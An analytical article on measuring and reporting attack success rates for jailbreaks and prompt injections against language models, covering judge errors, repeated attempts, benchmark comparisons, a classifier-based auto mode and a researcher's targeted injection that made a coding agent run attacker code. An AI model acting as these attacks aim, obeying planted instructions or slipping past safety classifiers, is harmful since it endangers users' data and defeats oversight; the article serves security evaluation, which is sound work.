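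Disagreement between the judges doesn't show which one is wrong, so Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, review the replies in the 22 categories. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89%, though Garak's rules were more accurate than Grok in four categories. GPT-5.2 is an imperfect reference. It matched 93% of 200 labels by one of the researchers, and 10 of its 14 errors were false positives.

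*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human annotators on 596 replies from the HarmBench project. Three annotators labelled each reply, and the majority label was used. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose models given a short grading prompt. Precision is the share of a judge's recorded successes that are real. The last column is calculated from the study's other figures.

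| Judge | Precision | TPR | Success rate on the same 596 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Of the four rates, only the classifier's is too high. The other three are valid lower bounds for these replies, but two of them are nearly useless. A leading model with a better prompt would probably miss far fewer successes than these small models.

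Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision. This works well on the data in the table, where 53% × 0.835 gives 44%. But precision depends on the true rate, so a tester can't apply the precision from one test to another. The classifier's FPR is about 16%, so if the true rate were 1%, the classifier would report about 17%, and multiplying by 0.835 would still give 14%. The correction based on TPR and FPR doesn't have this problem.

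A judge's overall accuracy also doesn't show whether its mistakes raise or lower the reported rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers break equally often, with a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system, yet the expected reported rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second, so the first seems safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. This happens if the TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first system but 90% and 30% on the second.

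They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed a ranking. In a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and others, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The wording of the request given to the judge can also change the rate. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, reports that HarmBench's classifier gave rates 71 to 87 percentage points apart for the same saved replies, depending on whether it was given the original harmful request or the attacker's disguised version.

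*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result. Four common judges did only slightly better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels for replies from four models under five kinds of attack. However, the sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged. Accuracy would be much higher on an ordinary test, where most replies are plain refusals that are easy to judge. The result is still worrying, because the flagged replies are the ones counted as successes.

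Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which nearly all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong. In the Garak study, a majority vote of three models was slightly less accurate than the best of the three. Requiring four of five judges to agree, as in AI4I's tests of Claude models, is stricter than a majority vote, so it should remove more false positives, but not mistakes that most of the judges share.

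### False positives over many attempts

The formula for judge error applies to single attempts. If a test makes *k* attempts at a goal and counts it as broken after any recorded success, false positives accumulate. For a goal that the attacker can never reach, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − FPR)^k,

if the judge's errors are independent. With an FPR of 3%, that is 26% for ten attempts and 95% for 100. Even an FPR of 0.1% gives 63% for 1,000 attempts. In practice, replies to the same request resemble one another and the errors tend to repeat, so the real figures are usually lower.

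A judge's false positives most inflate the success rates of attacks that rely on many attempts. Best-of-N keeps sending random variations of a request, and made up to 10,000 attempts per request in the study by Schwinn and colleagues. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They suggest collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first, which may be a false positive.

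*Escaping Alignment* (2026) also tested Best-of-N on a small Qwen model, using 4 million replies and two judges. People checked a sample and found that only 14% of the successes recorded by one judge, Granite, were harmful. On the 20 hardest requests, they labelled 97 replies that only Granite had flagged and found two harmful. The paper calls the rate on these requests a "judge floor" because it reflects the judge's errors and would hardly change if the model never complied. The forecasting methods described earlier could mistake these false successes for a small chance of real success, and predict that a persistent attacker would eventually break requests that may be unbreakable.

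### Missed successes

Judges also miss real successes. The judge in the *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of them in biology and 11% in cybersecurity, so the reported rates understate the two risks by different amounts.

Gao found that some judges' verdicts depend on how a reply sounds. Adding harmless text around a harmful reply, while leaving the harmful part unchanged, made the three general-purpose models reverse a correct verdict in 57% to 100% of cases. Adding just one sentence of refusal at the start reversed the verdict in 39% to 88%. Some models begin with a disclaimer and then comply, so a judge could make this mistake even when nobody is trying to fool it.

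Missed successes may be hard to notice because few people check replies that no judge has flagged. In *Escaping Alignment*, people labelled 96 such replies and found three that were harmful. Nearly all of the 4 million replies were in this group, so if 3% of them were harmful, over 100,000 successes would have been missed, compared with about 150,000 false ones from Granite. The two errors might roughly cancel in the overall rate, but most of the recorded successes on the hardest requests would still be false.

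### What counts as a success

Judges may also disagree about how much an attack must achieve to count as a success. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 runs of prompt injections against an agent, scored by two judges. Their rates of full success were close, at 5.6% and 5.3%. But the first judge found partial success in another 2.0% of runs and the second in another 7.3%, so the combined rates were 7.6% and 12.6%. If the threat model concerns only completed attacks, both combined rates are too high.

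The outcome an attacker wants sometimes happens without an attack. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injections in long documents, includes a control with no injection. On two tasks, one of them reviewing papers, the model still produced that outcome 3% and 7% of the time. These background rates made little difference there because the injections succeeded every time, but in a test with a success rate of 5%, a similar background rate could account for the entire result.

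### Harmless goals

A reported rate can be too high even when the judge correctly identifies compliance, because complying with some requests does no harm. Chu and colleagues compared jailbreaks using 160 requests that cover 16 kinds of use restricted by developers' policies. When sent once without a jailbreak, these requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and over 80% of the time in some categories.

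Chouldechova and colleagues attribute these high rates partly to the requests themselves. One request about adult content asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid. Many of the ten political requests discussed earlier ask whether the model *can* do something, so simply answering yes may count as a successful attack. One asks for campaign materials without mentioning politics, and Llama 3 answered it as a marketing request.

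Llama 3 refused the only one of the ten that clearly broke the policy. If a model refused that one and answered the other nine, the attack success rate would be 90% without any clear violation. Chu and colleagues reported over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented the result as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

If a share *h* of the goals is harmless and the model always complies with them, the observed rate is

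h + (1 − h) × α,

where α is now the true rate on the harmful goals. With 20% harmless goals and a true rate of 1%, a perfect judge of compliance would report 20.8%. A better judge of compliance can't fix this, because the error is in the list of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues did not go through the other 150 requests one by one, so the size of the error across the whole set is unknown.

### Attackers who see the grading

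An attacker with more information than the threat model allows can succeed more often than any allowed attacker. The attacker in *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) holds a planned conversation with the target. A jury of three models scores the replies against a checklist, and the attacker sees the scores and checklist results during the conversation. The same jury then decides whether the attack succeeded.

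The attacker succeeded 97.6% to 100% of the time by a lenient standard and 66.7% to 78.6% of the time by a strict one, which requires complete and usable detail. These ranges cover three runs, each with seven goals and six target models.

Real attackers don't normally see the tester's grading. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their rates as an upper bound for an attacker who sees only the replies. Seeing the grading can raise the rate in two ways. It can help the attacker find approaches that really work, or it can teach the attacker to get replies that the jury flags as harmful but that are no more harmful than before. The second is a concern because, in a pilot with 34 labelled replies, the jury wrongly flagged 5 of the 14 harmless ones (about 36%).

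Giving the attacker feedback can be realistic, because a real attacker can run their own judge. The tester can reduce the second problem by guiding the attacker with one judge and scoring the results with others. For example, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a fast scorer to steer the attack, then a panel of five other models to decide which attacks succeeded.

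The same question of access arises when an attacker sees a detector's confidence scores or trains on the test scenarios.

### Scenarios chosen because they break

Some attacks need a lot of resources, so testers may run them only on cases where a less demanding attack has already worked. For example, He et al. ran their adaptive attacks on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable.

Suppose an attack that uses little compute breaks 50 of 500 scenarios. The tester then runs an attack that uses more compute on only those 50 and breaks 40, for a success rate of 80%. That rate is valid for the 50 scenarios but could be ten times too high for all 500. Counting the 450 untested scenarios as failures gives 40/500, or 8%, which is a lower bound for the full set. An attacker who uses both methods breaks all 50, so the bound rises to 10%.

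Choosing strong attacks is different from choosing weak scenarios, because real attackers can also pick the methods that work best. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps the versions of each attack that had the highest success rates across the models its developers evaluated. This is compatible with a lower bound, except that luck may have helped the selected versions score highest. The benchmark also excludes any model that its developers used to create or tune the attacks, because those attacks would put that model at an unfair disadvantage in comparisons. A lower bound doesn't require this exclusion. If the threat model lets attackers practise on the target, successes from attacks tuned on it count in full.

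## How should a published rate be read and reported?

Anthropic publishes more detailed attack success rates than most developers, so its 2026 system cards are useful for seeing what conclusions such rates can support. For prompt injection, the cards report results from a fixed benchmark, which allows comparison with other companies' models, and from tests in which attackers refined their injections against some version of Claude.

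### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan built the benchmark with Anthropic, other developers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. It follows the firm's late-2025 competition but uses 28 new scenarios. In these, participants tried to make leading models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. The builders removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models. The attack set is static, although people adapted the attacks while writing them.

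Anthropic reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the best model from another company) and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may favor the other companies in one respect, because Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards but reached the other models through public services that may include some. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is not directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model in the competition that produced the attacks.

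The lowest rates rest on very few successes. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, Opus 5's one-attempt rate of 0.2% is about two successes, and the 0.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, is about six. Both models faced the same attacks, so only attacks that worked on one model but not the other help compare them. In the outcome most favorable to Opus 5, it resisted four of the six attacks that worked on Opus 4.8, and no other attack worked on it. If the two models were equally robust, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-attempt rate of 3.1% is about 35 successes, and chance can't explain that gap.

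### Different attackers, different rankings

The same system card includes two tests with attackers that had refined their injections. The table compares four Claude models, all with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. In the last two columns, a scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Coding test, 200 attempts | Browser test, 10 attempts |
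|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 11 of 129 (9%) |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 (20%) | 71 of 129 (55%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 (58%) | 81 of 129 (63%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 (18%) | 9 of 129 (7%) |

Sonnet 5 ranks last on the benchmark, narrowly, but first in the other two tests. Mythos 5 does nearly as well as Opus 5 on the benchmark, but attackers succeeded against it in more than six times as many browser scenarios. Chance could explain some of the ranking in the coding test, where the counts are small, but not the gap in the browser test.

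The tests use different scenarios and software as well as different attackers, so the table can't show which of these changed the order. But it does show the danger of choosing a model by the benchmark alone. A company choosing a browser agent from the first column would have preferred Mythos 5 to Sonnet 5, although without safeguards Mythos 5 was far easier to attack in the browser.

The card contains no results from people attacking Opus 5 directly. Anthropic had reported a live bug bounty of that kind for earlier models, but was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card in July 2026.

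### Five rates for one OpenAI model

Published rates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 400. The first row below is OpenAI's own figure, discussed earlier. The others come from Anthropic's system card and from a test Anthropic commissioned for its product announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Attacks | How successes are counted | Setting | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
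| GPT-Red's direct injections | By attempt | OpenAI's test environments | 0.05% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | One attempt | Public service | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Any of 15 attempts | Public service | 20.0% |
| Trajectory Labs' injections | By attempt | Codex, with automatic review of actions | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs' injections | By attempt | Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

Each of these five rates may be correct, but a headline that quoted any one of them as "the" attack success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol would mislead readers. Much of the difference between the first row and the rest is probably due to OpenAI having trained the model against GPT-Red, though direct injections are also a different kind of attack. The second and third rows differ only in the number of attempts, and the last two only in whether Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed its actions automatically.

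A company that publishes a rate has an interest in whether it is high or low. OpenAI chose to publish the lowest of the five rates, and its competitor Anthropic published the other four. Anthropic does mention that OpenAI released a new version of the automatic review a week before the announcement, which could change the fourth figure.

Developers also differ in what they disclose about human testing. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic named Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, as outside testers. OpenAI reported more than 400 external testers, and Google named four organisations. But neither the number of testers nor their names show how much effort they made. If 400 people each spent ten minutes, their total would be about 67 hours, less than the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs alone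 spent on Fable 5.1.

VentureBeat also criticised OpenAI for not publishing success rates for sustained attacks on GPT-5.2. It cited an independent test by the firm Promptfoo, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. Some of that rise may come from the change of format.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before many actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous, while other programs scan incoming material for planted instructions.

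To support the change, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections in 72 scenarios, ten times each. The testers kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic and had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. The result was the same for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

The first step in reading the 0.00% is to calculate how high the true rate for these attacks could be. By the arithmetic used earlier for repeated attempts at one goal, the 95% upper limit after *n* independent runs without a success is about 3/*n*. With 720 independent runs, the limit is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario may be close to ten copies of the same result. If they always agree, the test has only 72 independent results, and the limit is about 4%. Between these extremes, the effective number of runs is

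720 / (1 + 9ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a ρ of 0.5, that gives 131 runs and a limit of about 2.3%.

Results from other tests suggest that the limit is closer to 4% than to 0.4%. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 with extended thinking, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Some of this clustering may have come from the attacker building on its first success, but runs of one scenario are not independent.

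Neither limit applies to other kinds of attack. The test also provides little evidence about auto mode, because the same attacks almost never worked without it. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The attacks worked more often against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, where 137 of 720 succeeded. The result is therefore better evidence that the Claude models are robust against these attacks than that auto mode is valuable.

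The browser test in the Opus 5 system card is more informative about the safeguards. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode on, so auto mode blocked attacks that would otherwise have worked.

### A targeted attack on the same product

The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, tested how the 0.00% would hold up against an attack designed for Opus 5 in auto mode. Nineteen days after Anthropic's announcement, he reported success rates of 60% to 80% in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026). The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the agent ran the attacker's code.

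These percentages come from very few runs. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main attack worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger presents these results as small samples, not as a general success rate. The Wilson interval for three successes in five runs is 23% to 88%. Its lower end is far above 4%, but the interval is too wide to show whether the attack usually works or usually fails.

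The two results are compatible. The commissioned test averages over 72 scenarios, while Rehberger's figures describe one. If Trajectory Labs had included his scenario as a 73rd and recorded seven successes in ten runs, the overall success rate would have been 7/730, or 1.0%, and the share of scenarios with at least one success would have been 1/73, or 1.4%. An average close to zero can therefore include a scenario where attacks usually succeed, and real attackers can choose that scenario. The attacks also differed in purpose, since the commissioned test concerned harms such as data theft, financial fraud and phishing for passwords.

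Treating the 0.00% as a result for all attackers is a mistake. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying in July, before the company published the results, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". No test of 72 scenarios could support that claim. Anthropic is more cautious in the announcement itself, where it acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

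Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic responded that auto mode works as designed. If so, the disagreement is partly about the threat model. Rehberger argues that auto mode is no substitute for running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, so a user who relies on auto mode alone expects more than it was designed to provide.

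The announcement also contains less flattering figures that are more informative about the classifier. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In another study, the classifier failed to block 11% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands.

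These are rates for one safeguard, and a real attack must also get the model to attempt the action. They can still support Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default, because the alternative was approval by users. In the study with 1,053 commands, paid testers who saw the same commands stopped only 13.6% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful, but the gap is so large that the case for auto mode as an improvement on habitual clicking doesn't depend on the 0.00% figure.

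### What counts as breaking Fable 5?

The dispute over Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, was about what counts as success. Like Fable 5.1, the model passes some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it set the safeguards to be cautious and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions.

HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, reports Anthropic's announcement that external testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing. The term usually means one method that works on nearly any forbidden request. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed the safeguards using several AI agents working together.

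Both statements can be true. Suppose a tester tries one method on 100 forbidden requests. It gets a forbidden reply to 12 of them, and three of those replies would really help someone cause harm. The outcome depends on the criterion:

| Criterion for success | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one forbidden reply | Broken |
| Share of requests with a forbidden reply | 12% |
| Share of requests with a really harmful reply | 3% |
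| One method works on at least 90% of requests | Not broken |

Posting a few of the 12 replies proves that the safeguards can fail, but not that the method is universal. A developer's report of "no universal jailbreak" does not rule out any of the other results.

In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic has since also reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This criterion concerns how much harm a jailbreak could enable rather than how many requests it works on, so a narrow jailbreak could be critical and a universal one might not be, if its replies are of little use.

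The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes judging harder because it requires knowing which model wrote each reply. A forbidden-looking reply from Opus 4.8 gives the attacker only what the weaker model can provide. That may still be a failure of the whole system, but it is weak evidence that the attacker got past the safeguards to Fable 5's stronger abilities.

Even with an agreed criterion, 1,000 hours without success is compatible with a wide range of jailbreak rates. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour of work, the reasoning used for the 720 runs gives a 95% upper limit of about three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 people who each spent an hour on the released model would find about 30. A jailbreak within days of the release would then be unsurprising, even if the bounty was well run. The rate also depends on skill, since an expert may achieve as much in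 an hour as a beginner does in a hundred.

### What to report with a rate

In all these cases, readers could misunderstand a correct number because they didn't have enough information about the test. The short list below covers most of what they need, using the commissioned test of auto mode as the example.

| What to report | Why readers need it | Test of auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | It determines which attackers the rate can describe | Someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, to cause irreversible harm |
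| Attacker and date | Attacks become outdated | Attacks optimised against Opus 4.7, run on the software available on 17 July 2026 |
| Training against the attacker | It can lower the rate more than the vulnerability | Scenarios kept secret from Anthropic |
| Attempts | More attempts can break more goals | Ten in each of 72 scenarios |
| Judge error | False successes break the lower bound, and missed ones hide weaknesses | Not given |
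| Technique coverage | A low rate is no evidence about untried techniques | Not given |
| Human effort | It shows how hard people tried | Not given |
| Interval | It shows how much chance could matter | Not given, but about 0% to 4% by scenario |

The report also needs to describe the target exactly, including its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A jailbreak rate for one may therefore not apply to the other.

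Even when the reported rate is zero, the judge may have missed real successes. If it misses 23.6% of them, as the judge in the *AI Security Leaderboard* did, the upper limit by scenario rises from 4.1% to about 5.3%. A program that checks whether a file has left the test environment should miss far fewer, so it helps to say what kind of judge the testers used.

A developer could cover most of the list in a few sentences. For auto mode, a fair summary might read: "None of 720 injection attempts succeeded (72 scenarios, ten runs each). An outside company optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to auto mode. For attacks of this kind, the data are compatible with success in up to 4% of scenarios." This summary is less impressive than 0.00%, but Rehberger's result would not have contradicted it.

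If a developer publishes results from both a fixed and an adaptive test, the higher valid rate is the tighter lower bound, but the lower rate can still help readers understand what the safeguards stop.

### Why keep fixed benchmarks?

Anthropic warns that static benchmarks can create a false sense of security, yet continues to report one. Such benchmarks are still worth reporting because, once people have written the attacks, anyone with access to the benchmark can run it on a new model without hiring attackers. One pass through the Gray Swan benchmark takes 1,130 attempts, while the coding test takes 8,000 for each configuration and also requires a trained attacker.

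A fixed benchmark is also repeatable. When an adaptive attacker's success rate falls from one model to the next, the model may have improved or the attacker may have done worse by chance. When the attacks are identical, a tester can see which ones stopped working and which ones started. Fixed sets are therefore useful for finding accidental damage after an update, because an attack that used to fail and now works gives the developer a specific failure to investigate.

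An increase in the rate is usually more informative than a decrease. If many old attacks work again, the model has probably become easier to attack, because anyone could use them. If they stop working, the model may have learned to resist only those attacks, as GPT-5.6 may have done with GPT-Red's attacks.

Fixed benchmarks eventually saturate, as ART did, and its replacement may soon do the same. If only about two of the replacement's 1,130 attacks worked on Opus 5 in a single attempt, there was little room left for improvement in July. By September, Anthropic was calling Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on this benchmark.

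A fixed set of attacks can stay useful for longer if testers add new attacks and keep some of them private. When Rehberger published his findings, he hid part of his test site's address and restricted access to the site, partly so that he could use it again. If Anthropic changes auto mode, he can rerun the same attack to see whether it still works, then try to adapt it.
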